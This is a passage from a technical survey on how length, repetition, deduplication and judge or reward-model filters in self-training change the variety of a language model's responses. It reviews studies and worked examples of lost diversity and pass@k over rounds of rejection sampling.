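Length filters can also make a model's later responses longer or shorter, depending on the limit. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques, excluded from training any response over a set length. Compared with models trained without the filter, models wrote longer responses when the limit was 20,000 tokens and shorter ones when it was 8,000.

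Keeping overlong responses in the training data can make a model produce more of them. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model on ordinary examples together with 10,709 responses whose reasoning had run to 20,000 tokens and was artificially ended there. On difficult science questions, the share of responses that ran over the limit rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. The developers saw frequent loops and incoherent text in the data but did not measure them.

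A length limit can truncate long responses instead of discarding them. *s1* (2025) compared a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off 74% of the training samples, with a limit of 32,768, which cut off none. The model trained with the lower limit solved 30% of the 2024 AIME problems, while the other solved 50%. It also wrote about three times as much reasoning per problem as the other model, because its training data contained fewer complete endings and so fewer examples of moving from reasoning to an answer.

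These experiments show that a length limit changes accuracy and the length of later responses, and *Select2Reason* shows that long responses contain more reflection and backtracking. A limit could plausibly make particular strategies rarer over several rounds of self-training, but none of these experiments counted solution methods before and after filtering, and nobody appears to have measured this effect.

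### Repetition

Repetition rules count how often a response repeats itself, and their thresholds vary widely. *ReasonXL* (2026), a collection of translated reasoning, removes text with a run of at least 30 identical tokens or at least 15 identical phrases of two to five tokens. It also removes longer texts that a standard compression program shrinks to an eighteenth of their size or less. *JT-DA* (2025), on reasoning about tables, allows up to 20 repetitions. The theatre example is far stricter, with a limit of three occurrences of any four-word sequence.

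A strict limit on repetition excludes whole forms of writing. A villanelle is a 19-line poem in which two lines each occur four times, so the theatre rule would reject almost every correct one. It would also reject a proof about division by seven that opens each of its seven cases with "If n leaves remainder", and a list of safety instructions that all begin "Before you start the". The thresholds in *ReasonXL* would accept all of these and still reject output from a model that keeps repeating one phrase.

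A correctness check alone does not remove loops. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) trained programming agents on attempts that had passed every test. Some of these attempts still contained long runs of nearly identical actions, mostly reading files piece by piece, and training on them could severely lower performance. The researchers removed any attempt that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. The second condition also removes attempts in which an agent has good reason to read a long log from start to finish.

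Such rules are especially likely to remove reflection. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) points out that backtracking and reflection are cyclic, so a model can easily fall into a loop. Reflection and looping therefore look similar in the text. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a filter that removes responses with too many meaningless uses of "wait". *JT-DA* removes responses in which more than half of the tokens come from a fixed list of low-information words.

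During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the use of "wait" and similar words rose five- to sevenfold while the model was getting better at hard problems. In an experiment reported in *OpenThoughts*, deleting "wait", "but wait" and similar phrases from training examples reduced their average length from 11,600 tokens to 300. *OpenThoughts* concludes that self-reflection and long-form reasoning are essential to its models. This editing removes far more than a filter would, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of reflection than for the harm a repetition rule does.

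*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a rare direct test of a repetition filter in self-training. The experiment started from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ran for six rounds. In each round the model wrote 80 long documents, and the next model trained on 40 of them. The baseline chose these 40 at random. Each other version chose the documents that scored best on one measure, with equal numbers from four kinds of writing. The table shows the differences from the baseline after six rounds.

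| Documents chosen for training | Different three-word sequences | Vocabulary | Repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest repeated four-word sequences | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Highest average uncertainty of the model | +7% (not significant) | +4% (not significant) | −3% (not significant) |
| Least compressible | +17% | +17% | −7% |
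| Highest entropy rate | +42% | +30% | −19% |

The entropy rate in the last row measures how soon a text stops repeating earlier passages. For each word i in a document of n words, Λᵢ is the length of the shortest sequence starting at that word that has not occurred earlier in the document. The estimate is n log₂ n / ΣΛᵢ. Repetition lengthens these sequences and so lowers the estimate. The measure responds to long repeated passages as well as short ones, which may be why selecting on it worked better than counting four-word sequences.

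Surprisingly, the filter against repetition didn't reduce repetition. In every version of the experiment, Mitchell cut each training document off where four-word repetition began, which may have removed most of what the filter could have caught. The measures in the table are also averages over single documents, so they describe variety within a document. Eighty documents with the same structure and opinion could score well on all three. The experiment therefore doesn't support using a four-word repetition filter to preserve variety, but it cannot show whether such a filter removes refrains or proofs by cases.

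### Near-duplicates across responses

A repetition filter checks for repetition within each response, whereas near-duplicate removal compares responses with one another. The repetition filter applies a fixed rule, so a style's pass rate does not depend on how common the style is. With near-duplicate removal, the pass rate falls as a style becomes more common, because each new response is more likely to resemble one the developer has already kept. Rare responses therefore tend to gain share.

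ROUGE-L, a common measure of resemblance, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. "List three ways to save water at home" and "List five ways to save energy at home" share six of their eight words in order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.75. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would discard the second as a duplicate of the first, although water and energy are different topics. With a threshold of 0.85, it would keep both.

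Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SEDI-INSTRUCT*, compare these two thresholds on instructions that a language model writes as training prompts. The threshold of 0.7, from the earlier method Self-Instruct, removed about half of the instructions, and 0.85 removed roughly 20%. Self-Instruct had to generate about 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000 at the stricter threshold, and it discarded a larger share as the collection grew. Responses to a single prompt have more in common than the prompts do, so the same thresholds would probably remove more of them.

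For maths solutions, a developer can compare lists of equations instead of words. Suppose the five equation solutions that survived in the theatre example contain only two different lists of equations, and the two all-adults solutions share one list. Keeping one solution per list leaves two equation solutions and one all-adults solution, which raises the Vendi score by strategy from 1.82 to 1.89. The trial method is still missing because the other filters had already removed it. The result would also depend on how many versions of each strategy the model wrote, because a strategy written with many slightly different lists of equations keeps more solutions than one always written with the same list.

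*MusaCoder* (2026) applies a similar idea to programs for graphics processors. At first, the developers kept only the best verified program for each prompt, which severely narrowed the model's output. They then grouped the correct programs by structure, such as how they used memory and divided up the work, to preserve different implementations.

### Whose writing web-text filters remove

There seems to be no published count of which styles format, length and repetition rules remove from a model's own responses. The closest audits concern pretraining data, the mostly human-written web text a model first learns language from. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) applied the kind of quality classifier used for GPT-3 to articles from American high school newspapers. The classifier was more likely to rate an article as high quality if it came from a larger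 school or from a wealthier, better-educated or more urban area. Its ratings did not match other reasonable standards of quality, such as factual accuracy.

*AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) examined ten quality and English-language filters using 10.3 million website authors' self-descriptions. Some quality classifiers in effect selected by topic, and the language filters could miss English text from certain parts of the world. The language finding is the closest parallel to a language rule for responses, because filters meant to detect English also penalised regional ways of writing it.

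Both audits linked each text to its author's background or location, then examined how the filter treated it. A model's responses have no such authors, and their mix of styles changes from round to round, so we cannot assume that the bias in self-training is the same size as the bias on web pages.

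## What judge and reward-score filters remove

A judge or reward model can assess qualities that rules on surface features miss, such as whether an argument is sound. It outputs a score, so the developer also needs a rule for using the scores to decide which responses to keep. That rule affects how much a bias in the scores changes the mix of responses.

### From a score to a decision

An absolute threshold keeps every response that scores at least τ. Top-few selection keeps a fixed number or share of the highest-scoring responses, often separately for each prompt. An absolute threshold can drop hard prompts from training, whereas top-few selection within each prompt discards good responses to easy prompts and may keep poor responses to hard ones. As the model improves, a fixed threshold rejects fewer responses, while top-few selection keeps rejecting the same share.

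Stricter selection also magnifies the effect of a small bias. Suppose two styles are equally good and their scores are normally distributed with the same spread, but the judge scores the rarer style 0.3 standard deviations lower on average.

| Common style kept | Rarer style kept | Rarer rate divided by common rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 13% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 |

The judge's bias is the same in every row, so a developer who samples many responses and keeps only the best few narrows the mix more per round than one who removes only the worst half.

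### A minimum on every sub-score

Li and colleagues set a minimum on each of six scores when they selected training data for LegalOne, their family of models for Chinese law. Other models had written the reasoning, but a developer could apply the same filter to a model's own responses. Rule-based checks first enforced the limit on mixed language described earlier and removed duplicates and truncated or incomplete samples. A judge then scored each remaining sample from 1 to 10 on the quality of the reasoning, its consistency, its agreement with the answer, conciseness, language (including fluency and a consistent legal style), and overall value as a training example. The developers discarded every sample with any score below 7.

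A sample stays only if it meets all six minimums, so a single judge here acts as six stacked filters. A sample with scores of 10, 10, 10, 10, 9 and 6 averages 9.2 and is discarded, while one with six 7s stays. If the threshold applied to the average instead, excellent reasoning could make up for an odd style.

If 90% of samples met each minimum independently, only 53% would meet all six. The real share is probably higher, since one judge's scores for the same text tend to rise and fall together. Li and colleagues give no pass rates for this step.

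The judge checks that the reasoning is both complete and concise, so it may accept only a narrow range of lengths. The language criterion could remove a sound analysis of a tenancy dispute because it uses a tenant's everyday words. The developers sampled rare types of case more heavily before generating the data so that common ones would not dominate, but the filter can still leave every type of case argued in the same style.

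A judge with several requirements can keep rare examples while removing common ones. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, had a model write questions and answers about German statutes at four levels of difficulty. A reviewer model then discarded pairs if the question could not be answered from the statute, the statute did not support the answer, or the pair was redundant. It kept 23,905 of the 31,777 pairs. Most of the rejected pairs came from the two easiest levels, where paraphrases were common. The reviewer kept all 441 pairs of the rarest kind, which require combining several provisions, so their share rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

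None of the three criteria is about style, and the redundancy criterion mainly affects common material. The generator's instructions also allowed multi-provision questions only when the text supported a valid one, so weak examples may never have reached the reviewer.

### Familiar text

Judges and reward models may give higher scores to typical text. Researchers often measure how typical a text is by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Low perplexity means the text is predictable to the model used to compute it.

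In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) used 33,000 conversations in which people had compared responses from two models. They grouped the response pairs by difference in perplexity, then compared how often a judge and people chose each response. Most of the six judges in the main test tended to choose the more predictable, lower-perplexity response, and four did so more strongly than people. The tendency was usually similar whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. The six judges were early, weak models, but several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded more strongly to perplexity than people did.

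*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour responses from their own model family. Models from four open families judged one another's responses in 9,312 comparisons, and no comparison included the judge's own responses. Responses from the judge's family received 6.7 percentage points more support than others. Each token in them was also about twice as probable to the judge, and adjusting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This association doesn't show that predictability caused the preference.

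Other studies find that familiarity explains less. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges rated selections that contained no cues of a model's writing style. Their preference for their own selections was no longer significant after adjusting for quality and the judges' severity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. Self-preference remained on coding tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means none) but almost disappeared on health questions (1.03). *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity. At equal differences in perplexity, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones, so a judge may add to the effect of a language rule.

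*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that self-preference is real but small, uneven and largely due to style. In one experiment it cites, rewriting both answers in a single style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. In another, which used pairs of answers of equal quality, eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine disfavoured them.

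In self-training, all the candidates come from the same model or an earlier version of it, so a judge that added the same bonus to everything this model wrote would not change their ranking. The mix of responses changes only if the judge scores the model's more predictable responses above its less predictable ones. Comparisons between different models' responses are indirect evidence that judges do this.

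### Typicality in human preferences

Reward models learn from human preferences, which may themselves favour typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe the reward for response y to prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, π_ref is its probability under a base model (one trained only on general text), and ε is noise. A positive α means typical responses get a higher reward than equally useful unusual ones.

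Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in a dataset with human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised the predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other datasets, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some of those preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

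However, among equally correct responses, the typical ones may be clearer or better organised, and raters may reasonably call them more helpful. The estimated α therefore probably reflects some real difference in quality as well as the bias.

Even a modest α can compound over rounds. *Mind the Gap* covers a softer kind of selection in which each response gets the weight exp(r/β) instead of being kept or discarded, and a smaller β makes the selection stronger. Suppose two responses are equally useful and the model initially writes one of them R times as often as the other. If the base model and the initial model are the same and each round reproduces the weighted mix exactly, the ratio after t rounds is

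R^(1 + tα/β).

With R = 4 and α = β, the ratio grows from 4 to 16 after one round and 64 after two. If each round instead measures typicality with the current model, the exponent becomes (1 + α/β)ᵗ, and the ratio after two rounds is 256. The choice α = β is only illustrative. The measured values of α cannot be inserted directly because they were estimated from log-probabilities averaged per token.

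### Length, layout and hedging

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that annotators choose longer responses more often, so reward models can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such preferences by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping others similar. Reward models and judges preferred the more structured version 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Their preferences on vagueness and jargon differed from people's in more than half of cases. A filter with these preferences would remove far more continuous prose than numbered steps, as the judge does in the earlier worked example.

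Newer reward models don't all favour length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems. They also had a language model expand the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model was more likely to rank the correct solution above the incorrect one when the correct one was verbose. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to prevent a bias towards length, were less likely to do so, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one. A developer who replaces an old reward model with a new one may therefore start removing long solutions instead of short ones.

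When a stack also includes a maximum-length rule, a judge that favours long responses shifts the remaining responses towards that maximum, while a judge that favours short ones removes long responses in addition to those the rule rejects.

The same experiments found a more consistent bias against expressed uncertainty. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it. When only the correct answer had the phrase, the models' accuracy in choosing it fell by an average of 22.6%. Selecting by such scores would remove correct but tentative answers, along with the information they carry about when the model might be wrong.

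Reward scores also correlated with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models, and some were positive and others negative. A reward model may therefore give higher scores to a particular style that isn't the most common one.

### Responses of similar quality

A preference for one style matters most when candidates are otherwise about equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied open-ended requests that have many acceptable answers, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses to each of 50 prompts, and 25 comparisons for each of ten response pairs per prompt. They compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models (based on perplexity), six reward models and four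 judges.

All three kinds of score agreed less well with people when the researchers looked only at responses of similar quality, and when they looked at responses on which the human raters disagreed with one another. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes claims in the same work about how similar models' responses are, but it does not cover this result.

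Part of the fall is expected, because a narrower range of quality lowers the correlation even if the scorer makes the same errors. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error with equal variance, its correlation with quality is 0.71. Among responses whose quality has half the standard deviation, the correlation is 0.45. The finding therefore doesn't prove that judges get worse at assessing similar responses.

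A filter still has to choose among such responses, particularly after rules and earlier rounds have removed the obvious failures. Random differences in their scores cause only the chance losses described earlier, but a scoring preference for familiar wording or a certain layout shifts the mix of responses in the same direction every round.

### When the judge misses a correct answer

A judge can also remove a strategy by marking a correct but unusual solution as wrong. A check against a reference answer would accept any method that reaches that answer. A judge without a reference has to follow the argument, and it may mark an unfamiliar step as an error. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text with high perplexity may come from subjects the judge doesn't fully understand.

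The loss is greatest when the rare method solves problems that the common one does not. Suppose sixteen responses to a hard problem include fourteen that use the common method and get it wrong, and two that use a rare method and get it right. If the judge accepts 20% of the wrong solutions because they look plausible and 10% of the correct ones, the expected survivors are 2.8 wrong solutions and 0.2 correct ones. Fine-tuning on them would teach the model to use the common method on problems where that method fails. Pass@k can then fall over several rounds, because the model stops sampling the method that worked.

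*Mind the Gap* provides indirect evidence that judges miss correct answers. Some small models, such as Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters, could solve a fair number of maths problems, but with nearly every scoring method, selecting solutions by the model's own scores did not improve accuracy. When one model judged another's solutions, the gain was larger with a more capable judge and smaller when the model being judged was more capable. The experiments did not separate common from rare solution methods, and there seems to be no direct test of whether judges reject correct solutions more often when the method is rare.

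The loss of correct answers that contradict the user is better documented. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model got right, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models scored the answer matching the suggestion above the correct one in about 24% to 63% of cases. A filter based on these scores could remove responses that correct a user's mistake, even if the reward model ranks the right answer first when the user suggests nothing.

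### Agreement with people

The main argument for judge filters is that judges often agree with people and that much of what they reject is bad. The three verifiers in *Mind the Gap* usually raised the accuracy of the kept maths solutions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a finding that strong judges mostly favour their own answers on checkable tasks because those answers are right. An unusual response may also score low because it contains a mistake.

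Judges can agree very closely with human annotators on some tasks. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) report that a judge agreed with human annotators 89.86% of the time, compared with 91.63% between the annotators themselves. But they were labelling genre, style and tone, which are easier to agree on than quality. When Awuni and colleagues had overall quality compared, two annotators chose the same verdict for only 66.5% of 400 pairs. On those pairs, the panel of judges matched them 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.

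High overall agreement can also hide errors on less common cases. Wataoka and colleagues report counts for 2,238 pairs in which GPT-4 judged its own response against another model's, and it agreed with people in 88.0% of them. But people had preferred GPT-4's response in 87.6% of the pairs, so a judge that always chose GPT-4's response would have done almost as well. When people preferred the other response, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred the response that simply listed them, while GPT-4 preferred its own, which began by explaining that it could not see the user's surroundings.

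To know whether a judge is safe to use on an uncommon style, a developer needs to measure how often it agrees with people about text in that style. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with human raters could reduce diversity, because it would reproduce any preference they have for typical text.

### When scores bunch at the top

Judges that grade on a short scale may give most responses nearly the same high score. Suppose 100 responses include five graded 7 or lower, 35 graded 8, 50 graded 9 and ten graded 10. A threshold of 8 keeps 95 of them, a threshold of 9 keeps 60, and a threshold of 10 keeps ten, so no whole-number threshold keeps about a third. A threshold of 8 hardly filters the responses, while a threshold of 10 discards 90 of them based on small differences that the judge may not assess reliably.

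A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring responses may have to break ties. If ten responses are graded 10 and 50 are graded 9, a developer who wants 20 must choose ten of the 50. Choosing at random doesn't favour any style, though it can lose a rare one by chance. Ranking the tied responses by their probability under a language model would favour familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, that typicality acts as the tiebreaker when many answers are equally useful.

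Asking a judge to compare the tied responses in pairs brings other problems. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two responses were swapped, and judges chose the first response 77.8% of the time. This mostly adds noise if the order is random, but if the file lists responses by length or generation time, the preference for the first position becomes a preference for short or long responses. A judge may also return another tie. The researchers left a fifth model, Falcon 40B, out of their main panel partly because 88.5% of its judgments were ties.

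Bunching will probably increase over rounds because each round trains the model on responses that the judge scored highly. In *Mind the Gap*, the accuracy gained by selecting among the model's solutions fell to about zero within a few rounds. At that point, a filter that keeps only the few highest-scoring responses would still discard most of them, and any remaining preference for one style would keep changing the mix of styles without making the kept solutions more accurate.

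## Measured changes in diversity over rounds of rejection sampling

When researchers repeat the cycle of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, accuracy usually rises for a few rounds while the model's solutions become more alike. Studies disagree on whether the model also stops finding some correct answers. Most studies filtered only by checking the final answer, so they mainly measure how one filter and repeated training narrow the output. They measured diversity in models from 2023 and 2024 with at most 70 billion parameters, so the changes may be larger or smaller in current models.

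### Reports from model developers

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes an early sign of such a loss. The developers trained successive versions of a chat model on the best of its own samples. Version 3 learned only from samples of version 2, and it was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines in poems. The developers noticed this when they examined the model's output, but they did not measure it. They suspected forgetting, in which a model loses a skill that its new training data no longer cover. In later rounds they added the best samples from all earlier rounds.

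The reward scores used to pick the samples may have favoured unrhymed text, or the training set may have contained too few poems to maintain the model's ability to rhyme. Losing that ability is also different from losing variety, since a model could write many different poems that all rhyme badly.

Meta still used rejection sampling to train Llama 3, typically sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt and keeping the one that a reward model ranked highest (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It usually sampled from the best model of the previous round or the best one for a particular capability. Choosing a model by capability may prevent a regression like the one in rhyming, because the training data for a skill doesn't have to come from a model that has become worse at it.

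The recent paper *Never Stop Thinking* ran two rounds with automatically checkable filters. The first round raised the agent's score from 69.5% to 72.0% in continuous mode and from 51.5% to 63.5% in turn-based mode. Two versions from the second round scored 70.0% and 74.5% in continuous mode, and both scored 68.5% in turn-based mode. With 200 test scenarios, the confidence intervals are about 12 points wide, so the benefit of the second round is uncertain. Task scores like these do not measure whether an agent's responses have become more alike.

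### More correct solutions, fewer different ones

Wu and colleagues measured variety directly in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on commonsense questions, short Python programs, grade-school maths (the GSM8K dataset) and competition maths (the MATH dataset). In the first round, each model learned from the dataset's reference solutions. In each later round, it wrote 50 responses per problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the correct final answer.

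Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% in the first round to 68.9% in its best later round. On MATH, it improved from 11.6% to 15.4%.

After each round, the researchers sampled 50 responses per problem from Mistral-7B and separated the correct ones from the incorrect ones. They measured diversity in each group by distinct n-grams, embedding distance and, for maths, distinct equations. All three measures fell over the rounds in both groups. The paper plots the results as curves without printed values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

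Part of the fall in diversity among correct solutions could come from the size of the set. Distinct n-grams and distinct equations tend to fall as a set grows, and a more accurate model has more correct solutions among its 50 responses. But it also has fewer incorrect solutions, which should raise both measures for the incorrect set, and they fell there too. Embedding distance also fell, and it doesn't have this bias because it is an average over pairs.

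One of the test problems can be solved correctly in more than one way. The task is to find how many grams of chips someone can eat if they may have only 200 more calories and a 300-gram bag holds five servings of 250 calories each. A solver can calculate that 200 calories is 0.16 of the bag, or that it is 0.8 of a 60-gram serving. Both methods give 48 grams, so a filter that checks only the answer accepts both.

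Such a filter should not change the ratio between correct methods on any given problem, so the fall in diversity among correct solutions needs another explanation. Training itself may favour solutions that are already common, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations for STaR predict. The model may also generalise across problems. A method that often succeeds supplies more training examples, and the model may then use it even on problems where a rarer method works just as well.

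Accuracy rose mostly because later models more reliably solved problems that the first-round model could already solve in some attempts. Wu and colleagues collected the problems that a later model solved with its single most likely response but the first-round model did not. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the first-round model solved nearly all of them.

They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect response. DPO also reduced diversity, although embedding distance stayed slightly higher than with fine-tuning on correct responses alone. In a larger test, five rounds alternating fine-tuning and DPO also reduced the diversity of LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters.

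Wu and colleagues suggest that lower diversity may make models worse at unfamiliar problems. After training on GSM8K, Mistral-7B lost accuracy on algebra problems from MATH, both when the rounds used fine-tuning alone and when they alternated it with DPO. This pattern did not hold for the 70-billion-parameter model, which improved on MATH problems under the alternating method while its diversity fell.

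### Whether the model still finds correct answers

A model can lose variety and still solve every problem it could solve before. *Mind the Gap* tested for a more serious loss, that of the ability to solve some problems, in Qwen-1.5 models trained on solutions they had judged correct. For the model with 7 billion parameters, pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k on both GSM8K and MATH.

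The two results can occur together because pass@k depends on different problems at different values of k. In the invented example below, a model becomes more reliable on a problem it already solved often and nearly stops solving one it rarely solved.

| Problem | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@50 before | Pass@50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often solved | 60% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Rarely solved | 5% | 0.5% | 92% | 22% |
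| Average | 32.5% | 45.3% | 96% | 61% |

The next round of self-training will rarely have a correct solution to the second problem to learn from.

Pass@k at large k still fell when the much larger Qwen-1.5, with 72 billion parameters, judged the solutions instead of the model itself, but not when the researchers filtered by the true answers. Their explanation is that an imperfect judge accepts some wrong answers, and on some questions the model comes to concentrate on one of them. Filtering by the true answers keeps all solutions with wrong results out of the training set.

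This is compatible with the results of Wu and colleagues, who also filtered by true answers and found that diversity fell. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to the theatre problem, of which 20 correctly use equations, six correctly use the all-adults method, four correctly use trial, and 20 are wrong. After several rounds it writes 45 correct solutions, all with equations, and five wrong ones. In both cases at least one of the 50 is correct, so pass@50 doesn't change. But the Vendi score of the correct solutions, counted by strategy, falls from 2.37 to 1.

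Both patterns appeared in a single experiment in *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025), which presents a method for keeping solutions varied. The baseline was six ordinary rounds of preference training on Mistral-7B, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. Diversity, measured by distinct n-grams and by embedding distance, fell steadily, while the share of problems with at least one correct solution in 50 stayed roughly constant. On GSM8K, that share was about 98% in the most accurate round. Preference training differs from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but both used the true answers to sort the solutions.

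*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also found that coverage stayed stable when solutions were filtered against the true answers. In each round, two Gemma-2 models wrote ten solutions to every GSM8K training problem. The researchers kept at most one correct solution per problem, trained on 2,000 of these, and replaced the whole training set in the next round. They tested the models on 500 other problems.

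| Round | Pass@1, 2 billion parameters | Pass@20, 2 billion | Pass@1, 9 billion | Pass@20, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.9% | 76.0% | 66.4% | 88.4% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 83.0% | 81.1% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 56.0% | 83.0% | 82.3% | 89.4% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 83.2% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 57.6% | 83.2% | – | – |

The test required answers in the exact expected format, so part of the first-round gain may come from the models learning that format. After the first round, pass@20 hardly changed. On programming problems, the smaller model's pass@50 rose from 5.7% to 9.2% and then fell to 7.9% in the last round, a drop of only two problems out of 140.

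In their introduction, Costello and colleagues take the stable pass@20 and pass@50 scores as a sign that the models kept their diversity. Later they describe the same pattern as possible mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few highly probable outputs, and they report seeing less varied responses. Pass@k alone can't show which interpretation is correct.

Filtering against ground-truth answers does not always preserve coverage. In *B-STaR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B for one pass over the MATH training data, then trained it for nine rounds on its own correct responses. Distinct equations among correct solutions fell sharply. Pass@32 on MATH rose, then declined. In their comparison of methods, pass@32 was 57.2% after this kind of self-training, compared with 60.8% for a model fine-tuned only on reference solutions. Single-response accuracy was higher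 after self-training, at 23.0% compared with 17.0%.

This differs from the result in *Mind the Gap*, perhaps because the problems were harder. On GSM8K, pass@32 was above 88% for both kinds of model, so there was little room for a loss to show. Filtering by true answers also applies only to problems in the training set, so on a new problem the model can still use a familiar method that leads to the wrong answer. The training schedule matters too. When Zeng and colleagues restarted the optimiser (the procedure that updates the model's parameters) in every round instead of continuing it, pass@32 on MATH was 63.4%, higher than for the model that learned only from reference solutions.

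### Easy problems and larger samples

Easy problems can dominate the training data. If a model samples 50 responses per problem, a problem it solves 90% of the time yields about 45 correct solutions, while one it solves 4% of the time yields about two. When Zeng and colleagues tuned their settings, they limited how much extra correct solutions to the same problem counted, because most of these would otherwise come from easy problems. Costello and colleagues avoided the imbalance by keeping at most one solution per problem, though this also discards any other methods the model found.

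The largest losses of diversity also occur on easy problems. Qin and colleagues sorted problems by how often the model solved them. On problems solved at least 80% of the time, diversity fell by 43.8% among correct solutions and 53.4% among incorrect ones. On problems solved less than 20% of the time, it fell by 19.7% and 25.0%, respectively. Losing diversity on easy problems may do less harm, since the model has little left to learn from them, but even a 20% fall on hard problems could matter because repeated sampling is most useful there.

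Drawing more samples per problem did not by itself preserve diversity. Qin and colleagues compared 10 and 50 samples per problem and built at most five training pairs per problem in each round. The table gives the results for the most accurate round of each baseline run.

| Dataset and samples per problem | Distinct n-grams, correct | Distinct n-grams, incorrect | Embedding distance, correct | Embedding distance, incorrect |
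|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 10 | 0.345 | 0.454 | 0.111 | 0.168 |
| GSM8K, 50 | 0.309 | 0.380 | 0.106 | 0.168 |
| MATH, 10 | 0.647 | 0.557 | 0.247 | 0.304 |
| MATH, 50 | 0.612 | 0.540 | 0.228 | 0.283 |

Diversity was lower with 50 samples on every measure except one, where it was equal. This is surprising, because a larger pool should contain more rare solutions. One possible cause is that the researchers skipped any problem without both a correct and an incorrect response. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 40% with ten samples and 92% with 50. Larger samples would therefore bring more easy problems into training, and diversity falls most on easy problems. The most accurate round may also differ between runs, so some of the gap could come from different amounts of training.

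### Training without the rejected responses

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning ignores rejected responses, whereas many reinforcement learning methods make them less likely. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on maths problems, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a LLaMA-3.2 model with 3 billion. In each step, the model generated four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. RAFT++ trained only on the accepted responses, while GRPO also used the rejected ones. These steps are much smaller than the rounds in the other experiments, and the training ran for well over a hundred of them.

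The researchers tracked entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. For both models, entropy fell much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. RAFT++ also improved accuracy faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 steps and GRPO overtook it. The final difference in average accuracy over three maths tests was small. The Qwen model reached 56.1% with RAFT++ and 56.3% with GRPO, and the LLaMA model reached 27.6% with RAFT++ and 28.4% with GRPO.

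Xiong and colleagues conclude that rejected responses help a model keep exploring. The formulas suggest one way this could happen. For each response, GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation. If all four responses are correct, each reward equals the average, so the prompt has no effect on training. RAFT++ trains on all four, which makes already likely responses more likely. Consistent with this, when the researchers removed prompts with only correct or only incorrect responses from a simpler reinforcement learning method, entropy behaved better and reward rose slightly.

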